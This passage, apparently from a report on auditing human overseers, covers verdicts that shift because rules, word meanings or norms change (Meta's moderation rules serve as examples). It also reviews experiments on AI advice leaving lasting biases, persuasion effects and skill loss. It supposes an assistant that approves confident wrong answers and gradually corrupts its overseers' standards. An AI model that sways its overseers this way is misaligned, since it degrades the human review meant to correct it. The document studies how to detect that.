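Unlike the "K-12" query, which was wrong from the start, some verdicts are correct in January and wrong by July, although the case is the same. People may have learned new facts, a word in the case may have changed its meaning, or people may have come to accept a remark they used to condemn. The organization may also have rewritten the rule that the overseer applies. An overseer that keeps up with such changes will flip its verdicts, so the absence of flips may mean that it missed them.

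Content moderators on social networks deal with all four kinds of change. The networks publish many of their rules, so an outsider can often check which verdict a moderator was supposed to give on a particular date.

### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

On February 8, 2021, Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made, and on May 26 it stopped. Both announcements are in Rosen (2020), *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a post that Facebook kept updating. In February, Facebook described the claim as debunked and said it had consulted the World Health Organization and others. In May, it cited "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and advice from public health experts.

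A moderator who removed such a post in March and left it up in June followed the rules both times. In between, Facebook had only become less sure that the claim was false. The origin of the virus hadn't changed, and the company didn't say that anyone had shown the virus to be man-made.

New evidence or politics could have caused that. WTTW's *Facebook Won't Remove Posts Claiming COVID-19 is Human-Made* described rising global pressure to investigate the virus's origins, including the possibility that it came from a laboratory. The Express Tribune's *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) noted that President Biden had just ordered his aides to look into the question. An open investigation is a good reason to stop calling a claim debunked, but Facebook's short statements don't make clear whether the company had learned something since February or had been too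 confident then.

The February list also banned the claim that vaccines cause autism, and the May announcement didn't lift that ban. If a moderator had also started leaving up posts making that claim in June, the new policy on the virus's origin wouldn't have explained the change.

### A Polish word and a Kenyan one

Before the European elections of June 2024, a Polish party published a meme that called a Black man a "murzyn". Meta, Facebook's parent company, left it up. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, gives the word's history in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025). Polish speakers may have regarded the word as neutral in the 20th century. In 2020, the Polish Language Council called it archaic and pejorative and advised against using it in public. The main Polish dictionaries now mark it as offensive.

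An annotator who labeled a sentence containing this word neutral in 1995 and offensive in 2021 might have described ordinary usage accurately both times. But the word once meant "slave" and had negative connotations before the 20th century, so it may have seemed neutral mainly to people it didn't describe. Some Polish speakers still consider it neutral, and a minority of the Board didn't think it met Meta's definition of a slur.

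The majority noted that Meta's rules would have allowed the same meme without the word. An auditor can apply this idea by copying an old case and replacing the doubtful word with a neutral one. If outsiders object to the original but not to the copy, the problem is the word and not the opinion expressed.

Meta didn't update its list of slurs to reflect the change in meaning. It considered adding "murzyn" in 2023 but decided against it, partly because the word had historically been neutral and partly because its resemblance to other words could lead to wrongful removals. After the Board's ruling, Meta began a new assessment, according to *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025).

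In January 2024, Meta added "tugeges" to the list for Kenya, defining it as an insult to the intelligence of the Kikuyu, an ethnic group. Its software removed a user's comment for containing the word, and a moderator upheld the removal on appeal. In July 2025, after questions from the Oversight Board, Meta took the word off the list and restored the comment, though the word's meaning had probably not changed. A moderator who reversed the earlier verdict in August 2025 would have been applying the new list.

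### Claims that a norm has moved

A change in norms is harder to document, because no dictionary records which opinions people find acceptable. Abercrombie and colleagues suggested that #MeToo may have changed how a whole population judges some remarks. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, claimed that norms had changed in the other direction. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) reports that he wanted to lift restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". He also cited recent elections and "a cultural tipping point", according to GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes*.

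One example is the argument that women shouldn't hold certain military jobs, which Meta's old rules banned as a call for economic exclusion and its new rules allow. The words meant the same thing as before, and Zuckerberg's reason for the change was that such arguments had become a normal part of public debate, not that anyone had discovered something new about women in the military.

This is good evidence of what the company believed but weak evidence that the norm had changed. People vote for many reasons, and an election doesn't measure what they think of a particular remark. About 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States, according to the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. To document a change in norms, an auditor would need comparable samples of the public to judge the same posts at both dates. That would show whether moderators had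 changed along with the public or on their own. A later section discusses whether following the public counts as learning.

### Meta's rewritten rules on hateful conduct

Meta revised its "hate speech" rules on January 7, 2025, and renamed them "hateful conduct". The rules cover attacks on people based on protected characteristics such as race, religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. The February 2024 version banned calling people "mentally ill" on any of these grounds. The current version, Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, keeps the general ban but permits "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". So in December 2024 moderators had to remove a post calling gay people mentally ill, and a month later they had to allow it.

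The rules for migrants also changed. Meta protects them only from the most serious attacks, known as Tier 1. Tier 1 used to include claims that a group are thieves, but it now covers only more serious crimes. The Oversight Board therefore concluded that Meta now allows the claim that most migrants are thieves.

| Post, stated as the user's own view | Before January 7, 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
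| Gay people are mentally ill | Remove | Allow |
| Catholics are mentally ill | Remove | Remove |
| Most migrants are thieves | Remove | Allow |
| Most migrants are murderers | Remove | Remove |
| Some migrants are murderers | Allow | Allow |

Meta mainly argued that it had been removing too much. Zuckerberg and Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, wrote that people should be able to post what they can say on television or in Congress. According to FIRE, a free-speech organization that welcomed the changes, Meta also estimated that 10–20% of its daily removals were mistakes. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, was encouraged that Meta had recognized its moderation errors, but hoped the lighter rules would apply to everyone and not only to the most heated topics in American politics.

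Critics objected to what the new rules permit and to Meta's motives. GLAAD, an LGBTQ media advocacy organization, argued that the changes made the platforms unsafe. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who called them "a tactic to earn favor" and noted that Meta had deleted a sentence saying that hate speech may promote offline violence. Meta has since rejected claims that the changes led to more antisemitic content (The Jerusalem Post, *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*).

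An auditor who wants to know which verdicts changed should read both versions of the rules in full, because summaries contain mistakes. Schneider lists comparisons of Black people to farm equipment among the things Meta now allows, but Meta had only moved that ban to another paragraph, as The Independent noticed. Tech Policy Press describes the lack of protection for groups "described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes" as a change, but the old rules had an almost identical exception.

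Even the full public text only summarizes the rules that moderators use, which are much more detailed and usually secret, according to The Independent. Under one internal instruction, for example, moderators must leave a post up if it's unclear whether an accusation refers to more than half of a group. Meta followed this instruction when it left up a German post saying that the country needed no more "gang rape specialists".

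Counts of removals can't replace an audit with fixed cases. GCN reports that removals of hateful content fell by 79% after the changes. But Meta had also begun to rely more on user reports and less on scanning posts itself. Removals would fall by 79% if moderators saw 30% as many hateful posts as before and removed them at 70% of the earlier rate (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21). They would also fall by 79% if moderators saw 21% as many hateful posts and judged them exactly as before.

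### A change can be authorized without being right

Meta is entitled to write its own rules, so a moderator who now allows posts calling gay people mentally ill is doing the job correctly, whether or not the new rule is a good one. The Oversight Board criticized Meta for announcing the rule hastily, outside the regular procedure, and without publishing any prior study of its effects on human rights. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand.

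The Board also recommended removing the word "transgenderism" from the rule. The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board's warning* explains that the Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations don't. In March 2026, Meta said it was still assessing whether the change was feasible, and the word remains in the rule.

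A verdict can also be right when the rules don't authorize it. A Polish moderator who removed the meme in June 2024 would have gone against Meta's list of slurs, but a majority of the Board later reached the same verdict. An auditor who compared the moderator's decision only with the list would have counted it as an error.

An auditor can check whether a flip was authorized by looking up who approved the new rule and when. But if the auditor ignores all authorized flips, corruption among the people who write the rules will go unnoticed. Suppose the managers of an AI review team have used an assistant for a year and now tell overseers to prefer "decisive" answers. The overseers accept more confident answers because their instructions require it, so the auditor finds that every flip was authorized. The managers should therefore judge an audit set too, and someone who hasn't used the assistant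 should review their changes to the instructions.

### Judging the same posts under both rules

The Oversight Board judges posts under two versions of the rules when both are relevant, because posts stay online and Meta applies its revised rules to old ones. For the Polish and German posts, the result was the same under both versions, since the bans on slurs and on calling most migrants sexual predators hadn't changed. Meta had left both posts up, but a majority of the Board ordered their removal while other members disagreed, which shows that judges can reach opposite verdicts under the same rules.

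An auditor can apply a similar check to moderators whose earlier verdicts are on file. Suppose a team judged 200 posts in December 2024, under the old rules, and removed 120. In July 2025, the same moderators judge the posts again under both the old and the new rules, with a few weeks between the two rounds. They judge a random half of the posts under the old rules first and the other half under the new rules first.

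| Posts removed, out of 200 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 120 | 118 |
| New rules | Not yet in force | 70 |

An ordinary audit would show only that removals fell from 120 to 70. In the extra round, the moderators apply the old rules and still remove almost as many posts as before, so the new rules caused nearly all of the drop.

Suppose a second team's removals also fell from 120 to 70, but the team removes only 90 posts when it applies the old rules in July. The new rules then account for 20 of the 50 fewer removals. The other 30 must come from a change in the moderators or their circumstances.

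The auditor should compare the two rounds' verdicts under the old rules, post by post. If a quarter of the verdicts flip, as with the crowdworkers, and the posts are independent, the margin of error is about 14 posts. The first team's difference of 2 is within that margin, but the second team's difference of 30 is far too large to be chance (*z* = 4.2).

An employer that plans its own rule change can get the missing verdicts by having overseers judge the posts under the draft rules before they take effect. This shows how much the new rules would have changed the verdicts in December. If the new rules would have reduced removals by only 20 in December but reduce them by 48 in July, the overseers may have come to read them more leniently.

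### Whether anyone can still apply the old rules

The check assumes that moderators can still apply the old rules as they did in December, which may not be true. After six months they may have forgotten conventions that nobody wrote down. They may also remember the old rules as harsher than they were and remove posts they would once have allowed. Their verdicts would then differ from the snapshot even if their own standards hadn't changed.

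A match with the snapshot can be misleading too. A moderator may still remove a certain insult because it remembers that the old rules banned it, but have become more lenient where the rules leave room for judgment. Borderline posts matter most here, because a moderator can't get them right just by remembering the rules.

Some rules also depend on facts outside the text. In January 2025, Meta kept its definition of slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation". If a moderator applies that definition to an old post, the auditor has to specify whether they should use what people knew about the word at the time or what they know now. Even when told to use the earlier knowledge, moderators may find it hard to ignore what they have learned since.

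Before collecting old-rule verdicts, the auditor can give the moderators a short test on posts from the old training materials that aren't in the audit set. If the moderators can't reproduce the official verdicts on those posts, a mismatch between their old-rule verdicts and the snapshot's is hard to interpret.

Another solution is to use newcomers, so that nobody has to go back to the old rules. The auditor randomly assigns half of them to be trained on the old rules and half on the new ones, and the difference between the groups estimates the effect of the rules. The newcomers can also help explain the second team's other 30 posts. Those trained on the old rules have read the same news as the moderators but haven't spent six months doing the same work. If they also remove about 90 posts, wider circumstances are a likely explanation. If they remove about 120, the moderators have probably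 changed. The auditor again has to allow for copying error.

Posts that require the same verdict under both versions provide a simpler check. Moderators should still remove the claim that Catholics are mentally ill, for example. If they begin to allow it, they have extended the new permission beyond what it covers. This check works best for clear cases, because Meta also added a general statement that it wants to leave room for insulting language in political and religious debates. A moderator might reasonably read that statement as a reason to be more lenient in borderline cases, even under a ban whose wording hasn't changed. The minority of the Board cited the company's wish for more free expression when it argued for leaving the German post up.

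### What to record with each case

Each case in the audit set needs a date, a place and a short note on the circumstances, and the overseer should see these both times it judges the case. Meta's rules tell moderators to consider, in some cases, whether there is an election or an ongoing conflict. The Board's majority relied partly on the approaching election when it ordered the removal of the Polish and German posts. A moderator who saw those posts undated, when no election was near, might judge them differently even if the standards hadn't changed.

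The instructions stored with each case should include internal rules and any lists of slurs or false claims. A link to the current rules isn't enough, since the page will change. Meta's change log lists 25 versions of its hate speech rules from May 2018 to February 2024, about one every three months. Eight of them date from 2020. If an audit had collected its second verdict 12 weeks after the first, the rules would often have changed in between.

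The same applies to AI overseers. For an answer about a drug dose, the custodian would record the medical guideline in force and the version of the reviewing instructions. If the guideline changes in March, the auditor can tell which reversed verdicts the change could explain. Overseers should also record which version they used, because one who hasn't read the new guideline may still be applying the old one.

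### Retiring cases without hiding drift

Cases whose correct verdict has changed shouldn't count toward an estimate of drift. But the auditor needs to set the rule for removing them before seeing the later verdicts. Otherwise it's tempting to look through the verdicts that changed and remove every case whose January verdict now seems outdated.

Suppose overseers judge the same 200 answers in January and July. Forty verdicts change from reject to accept and 20 from accept to reject, a net shift of 10 percentage points toward acceptance (*z* = 2.6, P = 0.01). The overseers then review the changed verdicts. They call 25 of the 40 earlier rejections outdated because they now think those answers are fine. They call only 5 of the 20 earlier acceptances outdated, because most of those changes look like ordinary mistakes. After they remove these 30 cases, 15 changes remain in each direction and the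 net shift is zero. If the overseers' standards have slipped, this review hides the slip, because they used the new standards to decide which cases to remove.

In July 2025, a moderator who agreed with Zuckerberg that Meta's old restrictions were out of touch could easily have removed all the old posts about immigration and gender from the comparison. But a change in the moderators' own attitudes would be most likely to show in their verdicts on those posts.

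A safer rule is to retire a case only when a dated document, such as a retraction, a new medical guideline or revised instructions, changes its required verdict. Someone who hasn't seen the July verdicts applies the rule to every affected case, whether or not its verdict flipped. Suppose a new guideline affects 6 of the 200 answers in the example, including 5 that went from reject to accept. Without these 6, there are 35 flips toward acceptance and 20 toward rejection, and the shift falls only to 7.7 points (P = 0.04). The auditor keeps the retired cases on file and reports the result both with and without them.

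Some cases will seem outdated even though no document explains why, especially if a norm may have changed. These should stay in the main count with a note, because a suspicion that the world has changed isn't enough to exclude them. The auditor can still investigate them.

### Replacing cases in overlapping batches

The custodian also needs new cases, because an audit set from last year may not include this year's problems. If the custodian replaces the whole set at once, the new snapshot records the overseers' current standard with no link to the earlier one, so any drift up to that point becomes part of the new baseline.

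The example schedule avoids this because each new set makes its first appearance in the same weeks as the previous set's second. The custodian can continue in the same way for a year:

| Set | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 13–16 | Weeks 25–28 | Weeks 37–40 | Weeks 49–52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | Second | | | |
| B | | First | Second | | |
| C | | | First | Second | |
| D | | | | First | Second |

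Each set measures the shift over 12 weeks. Adding the four shifts gives an estimate for the year, but their random errors also accumulate. With 360 pairs per set and a flip rate of 25%, the standard error is about 2.6 points for each shift and about 5.3 points for the total. If overseers become 2 points more lenient every 12 weeks, the total of 8 points will often not be statistically significant.

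To detect slow drift, the custodian can add another set in weeks 1–4 and not show it again until weeks 49–52. With the same number of pairs and the same flip rate, a direct comparison has a standard error of only 2.6 points, so a shift of 8 points would be easy to detect. But the correct verdicts have more time to change over a year, so more of these cases may have to be retired.

New sets should come from the same kinds of work as the old ones, with extra cases on any topic where many have been retired. After January 2025, for example, an audit of Meta's moderators would have needed new posts about gender and immigration, with first verdicts made under the new rules. Without them, the audit would have had little evidence of how moderators were using their new discretion on those topics.

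## Experiments on whether AI influence lasts into unaided judgment

However carefully the custodian chooses and replaces the cases, the audit can detect only influence that outlasts the AI's advice, because it records only the verdicts that overseers give without that advice on display. If an assistant influences overseers only while its comments are visible, the audit will find nothing, even if the overseers follow every recommendation in their ordinary work.

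Suppose an assistant tends to approve confident answers, including wrong ones. It could affect an overseer in several ways.

| Effect on the overseer | Example | Verdicts with the advice hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Following advice on the spot | Accepts a wrong answer because the assistant approves it | No change |
| Carried-over bias | Has picked up the habit of accepting confident answers | More confident answers accepted |
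| Lasting change of attitude | Now believes that hesitant answers do users more harm than occasional errors | More acceptances wherever that belief matters |
| Loss of skill | No longer notices certain errors without help | More answers with those errors accepted |

An employer can measure on-the-spot influence separately by hiding the advice on a random share of ordinary cases. In the example schedule, the software already hides the comments on 12 of each day's 40 answers, and it can choose all of these at random except the audit cases. If overseers accept 60% of the answers with comments and 52% of those without, the comments raise acceptance by 8 percentage points. This effect matters because most of the verdicts used for training come from answers with comments.

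Comparing an overseer's performance with and without the assistant can't show a loss of skill. An overseer who catches 90% of errors with the assistant and 70% without it may never have caught more than 70% alone. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person who has changed from one who is only missing a useful tool. To tell them apart, the auditor has to compare the overseer's unaided verdicts from before and after working with the assistant.

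### Errors that stayed after the advice stopped

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used an invented disease to test whether people keep an AI's bias after its help ends. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and diagnosed the patient by which color was in the majority. Some participants also saw a simulated AI system's label for each image. The labels were wrong on every image with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and correct on all the others. People could easily judge the 40/60 images without help.

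In one experiment, 100 online participants judged 60 images with the system's labels and 99 judged them without. Everyone then judged 25 more images unaided. On the critical images, the assisted group's error rate was 35% while the labels were shown and 18% after they were removed. The other group's error rates in the same two phases were 6% and 5%. A little under half of the assisted group's extra errors therefore persisted without the labels.

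In another experiment, the error rate was 37% with the labels and still 33% after the labels were removed. A second group did the unaided part first and had an error rate of 7%, which rose to 37% once the labels appeared, so practice alone hadn't protected them.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to return to careful work, or may have learned the system's wrong rule. Their results on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells favor the second explanation, because carelessness alone would not make people prefer either diagnosis. In the first of these experiments, people who had used the system gave the diagnosis that matched its bias on an average of 2.91 of five such images, compared with 2.15 in the control group (a standardized difference of *d* = 0.37, usually considered small). In the second, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65 (*d* = 0.61).

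Later experiments with the same kind of task found the effect again. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe one that Vicente and others (2025) ran with medical trainees. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) recruited 243 online participants, including a control group that never had the system's help.

| Errors on critical images, all judged unaided | Earlier had the biased system | Never had it |
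|---|---|---|
| Online participants, 2023 | 18% | 5% |
| Medical trainees, 2025 | 26% | 1% |
| Online participants, 2026, no warning | 24% | 6% |
| Online participants, 2026, warned that AI can err | 15% | 6% |

The evidence that a warning helps is weaker than the last two rows suggest. The unwarned group made significantly more errors than the control group and the warned group didn't, but the two assisted groups didn't differ significantly. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, warned participants did make fewer errors overall, though that experiment had no unassisted group.

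Knowing that the system made mistakes didn't keep participants from adopting its errors either. In the 2026 experiment, 81% of the unwarned participants reported noticing errors in the system's advice, and they estimated its error rate at 19% on average, close to the true 17%. An overseer's accurate opinion of an assistant's reliability is therefore poor evidence that the overseer hasn't adopted its errors.

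A bias this specific could easily go unnoticed in an audit's overall error rate. If the assistant gets only 10% of the audit cases wrong, and the overseer's error rate on those cases rises from 5% to 18%, the overall rate rises by 1.3 points. Detecting that would take many thousands of pairs. The auditor should find out which kinds of cases the assistant gets wrong and include more of them.

But participants in these experiments began the unaided images straight after the assisted ones, and the 2026 experiment took about 13 minutes in all. The 2023 paper describes the influence as long-term, which its design can't show.

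### Feedback loops between people and AI

People who pick up a system's errors may later label data for the next system. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, created such a loop in the laboratory. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, which then classified 65% of new groups as "more sad".

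The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. If labels are entirely random except that 53% of them are "sad", a network can't predict any individual label, so its best strategy is to answer "sad" every time and be right 53% of the time. When the researchers trained a network on labels like these, it did that. When they used correct labels and switched just enough of them to create a 3% bias, the network's bias was also 3%. A small shift among overseers is therefore more dangerous if their verdicts are inconsistent, at least when the model trained on them has to give a single answer.

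The network then advised 50 new people. On each trial, they gave their own answer before seeing the network's, and could change it afterward. Before this stage, they had called 49.9% of the groups of faces sad. Among their first answers, that share rose to 50.7% in the first block of trials with the network and 61.4% in the last. They couldn't have been copying, since they hadn't yet seen the network's answer for that group of faces.

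When participants received answers from other people instead of the network, their first answers hardly changed. This was partly because the human advisers were less biased than the network, but the label also mattered. Participants reached only 55.3% when the network's answers were labeled "another participant", and 54.6% when human answers were labeled as AI.

In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. They worked with several algorithms, including one that was always correct and one that overstated the percentage by about 25 points. With the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates went from an average of 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high (*d* = 0.28). With the correct algorithm, the average size of their errors fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 (*d* = 0.32). Participants believed the correct algorithm had influenced them more,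 although the two had about equal influence. An audit that presented the same dots again could find changed estimates in both cases. The researchers could tell which change was an improvement only because they knew the true percentages.

Influence didn't require advice either. In one experiment, a hundred people judged who was most likely to be a financial manager. Some saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. They chose a white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterward. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. An overseer could likewise come to see an assistant's typical answers as normal just by reading them.

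Glickman and Sharot tested all of this within single experiments and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how long the bias lasts.

### Attitudes weeks and months after a conversation

Persuasion researchers have waited longer to retest participants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated their agreement once more.

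| Effect compared with the control group | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

So about 14% of the AI systems' effect remained. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported an earlier experiment with GPT-4o in which between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Influence therefore doesn't seem to fade at a constant rate. If 40% survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. Part of the change seems to disappear within weeks while another part lasts much longer, though the experiments used different models and issues.

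Some beneficial effects have lasted better. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI system then answered those reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction remained two months later. If people changed their minds because the evidence was good, they learned something, and an audit would detect that change too.

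Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen (2026) with 375 people who held strong misconceptions about psychology. One group discussed their misconceptions in personalized conversations with an AI system, another read a textbook correction, and a third had a neutral AI conversation. The personalized conversations reduced belief the most at first. After two months, both corrections still reduced belief more than the neutral conversation. They warn that the gap between groups can narrow or widen because the comparison group changes. An auditor who follows only the overseers with an assistant would miss changes in the comparison group.

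*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found an effect that did not fade over two weeks. Conversations with an AI system raised a measure of intellectual humility by 0.187 points more than the control condition, both immediately and after 14 days. Being more willing to admit error is probably good for an overseer, but it could still reverse verdicts. A humbler overseer might feel less certain and so reject fewer answers, or might consult colleagues more.

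The study closest to Wei Dai's worry about values is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). A chatbot tried to change the moral judgments of about 50 people. On an index of how far their judgments moved in the intended direction, they scored 0.087 right afterward, compared with −0.020 after a neutral conversation. Two weeks later the scores were 0.158 and 0.030. The gap hadn't shrunk, but the later result was only just significant (P = 0.043) after the researchers removed two outliers. The finding needs a much larger replication before anyone relies on it.

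Lasting influence may rest on false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with how many of the claims were false. An auditor therefore can't sort good influence from bad by asking overseers whether the assistant seemed honest.

### Losing the ability to see a flaw

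An overseer whose standards haven't changed may also start accepting bad answers because it no longer notices their flaws. In an audit, this looks the same as growing leniency. To tell the two apart, the auditor can take a case that flipped from reject to accept, point out the flaw, and ask for another verdict. If the overseer now rejects the answer, it probably missed the flaw before. If it sees the flaw and still accepts the answer, its standards may have changed.

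Several experiments suggest that help from AI can reduce later performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that, in tests of arithmetic and reading comprehension, people who lost access to an AI system after 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. But people can give up without having lost a skill, and 15 minutes is little time to lose one. They may have resented working without help they had just been using.

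A better-known classroom experiment now looks less conclusive. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some high-school mathematics classes a general chatbot for practice, some a chatbot designed as a tutor, and others neither. A few minutes later, everyone took an exam without AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reproduced the published results and recalculated their uncertainty because the 2,848 observations came from only 44 classrooms.

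| Difference from classes without AI, as a share of the maximum score | General chatbot | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with AI | +0.137 | +0.361 |
| Exam without AI | −0.054 (95% interval −0.124 to 0.015) | −0.004 (−0.042 to 0.033) |

The gains during practice are clear, but the loss on the exam after using the general chatbot could be due to chance. The loss was significant in the original analysis (P = 0.015) but not in the corrected one (P = 0.11). The original analysis allowed for similarities between pupils in the same classroom, but its method can understate uncertainty when there are few classrooms and they are unevenly divided between the groups. An audit of only six overseers has the same problem. The experiment still shows that pupils can do better work with AI without doing better afterward.

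*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks. Each week they judged whether items were true, first alone, then with an AI system, and then alone again on new items. Their accuracy on the new items fell from week to week, and more steeply than their accuracy in the first part. The conversations corrected particular false beliefs without teaching people to recognize new ones. Growing boredom might explain some of the decline, since the new items came at the end of each session.

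Skilled professionals are a closer match for overseers. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, at four Polish centers. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI assistance was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. With about 1,400 examinations, a fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

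But the study was observational and compared different patients before and after AI was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the doctors may have been busier, or something else may have changed at the centers. Without similar centers that stayed free of AI over the same months, we can't tell how much of the fall came from using AI. An audit could remove the difference between patients by showing doctors the same recorded examinations before and after. This would test whether they still notice adenomas on a screen, but not how well they move the camera.

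Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular tests with the AI switched off, and a rate of change

$$\text{drift rate}=\frac{Q_H(t_2)-Q_H(t_1)}{t_2-t_1}$$

where *Q*ₕ is a person's unaided performance at each date. They tried out their framework only in a simulation. The measure is useful for cases with known answers, but a stable score can hide a change in how someone judges.

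In an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente (2026), which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed, all 221 people had AI support while learning to diagnose cases, but only one group was also told after each case whether it had been right. Later, without AI, this group was correct on 66% of cases overall, about the same as the other two groups. It did better on cases that depended on a criterion nobody had told participants about (56%, compared with 48% and 46%), and worse on cases with known criteria (74%, compared with 78% and 80%).

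People may have done better on the hidden-criterion cases because the feedback taught them the criterion, or only because they had become readier to answer "positive", which was the correct diagnosis in all of those cases. An auditor should therefore include cases in which the same feature, such as a confident tone, appears in both good and bad answers. An overseer who has learned something will judge both kinds better, while one who has only become more lenient will judge the good answers better and the bad ones worse.

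### When a changed mix of cases moves the standard

An overseer's standard can also shift without any advice or argument. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people many dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral ones as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject innocuous ones. This happened even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to resist it.

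This could easily happen to overseers, because developers try to make bad outputs rare. Suppose 20% of an AI system's answers gave dangerous advice in January and only 2% do in July. Overseers may begin to reject answers that are merely blunt or incomplete. If developers train on these verdicts, the system becomes more cautious, truly bad answers become rarer still, and overseers may again widen what they count as bad. Their standards would then have shifted without anyone persuading them, and possibly without any influence from the system.

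Whether a wider category is a mistake depends on the overseer's job. It makes sense to compare answers with each other when picking the worst few each day for repair. But an overseer rejecting dangerous advice shouldn't widen the category just because other answers have improved, since their improvement doesn't make a given answer more dangerous.

A fixed audit set can detect the change but can't show its cause. The shortage of bad answers could also make overseers stricter while an assistant makes them more lenient, and the two shifts could cancel out.

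The auditor can reduce the problem by recording the share of bad answers in the overseers' ordinary work and keeping it similar around both snapshots. For example, overseers could judge the same balanced mix for a few days before the audit cases appear. To measure the effect directly, the auditor can randomly give some overseers a queue with 20% bad answers and others a queue with 2%, without changing how much they use the assistant. If only the 2% group becomes stricter, the lower share of bad answers is responsible.

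### Minutes in the laboratory and months at work

Most of these experiments are very short compared with an overseer's job, but how long participants are in contact with the AI is separate from how long afterward they are tested without it.

| Evidence | Contact with AI | Delay before the later judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue images with a biased system | Minutes | None |
| Faces and moving dots | One session | Seconds |
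| Mathematics practice | One session | Minutes |
| Moral judgments | One brief conversation | Two weeks |
| Political conversations | About 14 minutes | Up to ten months |
| Colonoscopy | Up to three months of routine use | Not fixed; AI remained in use |

A short delay is realistic for the example schedule, because overseers judge the audit cases on the same days that they use the assistant. An unaided verdict may come a minute after one of the assistant's comments. The laboratory results are good evidence that such an audit could detect a carried-over bias, but they provide little evidence of whether the bias would remain after the employer withdrew the assistant.

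The short contact is the larger gap, because overseers work with an assistant for months. *Talk2AI* (2026) notes that existing studies often measure only immediate changes, and it provides data from people who discussed one topic with the same AI system over four weeks. That is still much shorter than a year of daily reviewing. A later section describes trials that could isolate the effect of repeated contact.

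Small lasting effects would matter if they added up. Suppose each week with an assistant moved an overseer's judgments by 1 point and 14% of every movement lasted, as in the political conversations. After 50 weeks, the lasting part would be 7 points. But later weeks may add nothing if the overseer has already heard everything the assistant has to say. An overseer may also become more skeptical after catching the assistant's mistakes. No study described here measured which of these happens.

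Ordinary leave can give an employer some evidence of whether the assistant's influence lasts. When overseers return from several weeks away, they can judge some old cases before the employer turns the assistant's comments back on. If their verdicts have moved back toward the January snapshot, at least part of the shift depended on recent contact with the assistant. The auditor would need to combine results from many overseers and compare them with results from people who took leave from the same work but hadn't used the assistant, since rest can also change verdicts.

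## Why a judge's explanation of a changed verdict is weak evidence

An overseer's explanation of a changed verdict may not give the real reason for the change. Suppose an overseer rejected an answer about a drug in January, accepted it in July, and attributes the change to having since learned that the drug is safe. If that is why the verdict changed, the change reflects learning. But people often give confident reasons for choices they never made. In experiments on choice blindness, a person chooses something and the researcher secretly presents a different option as that person's choice. Many people don't object and go on to explain why they preferred it.

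### Reasons for choosing the other face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the one they had rejected instead.

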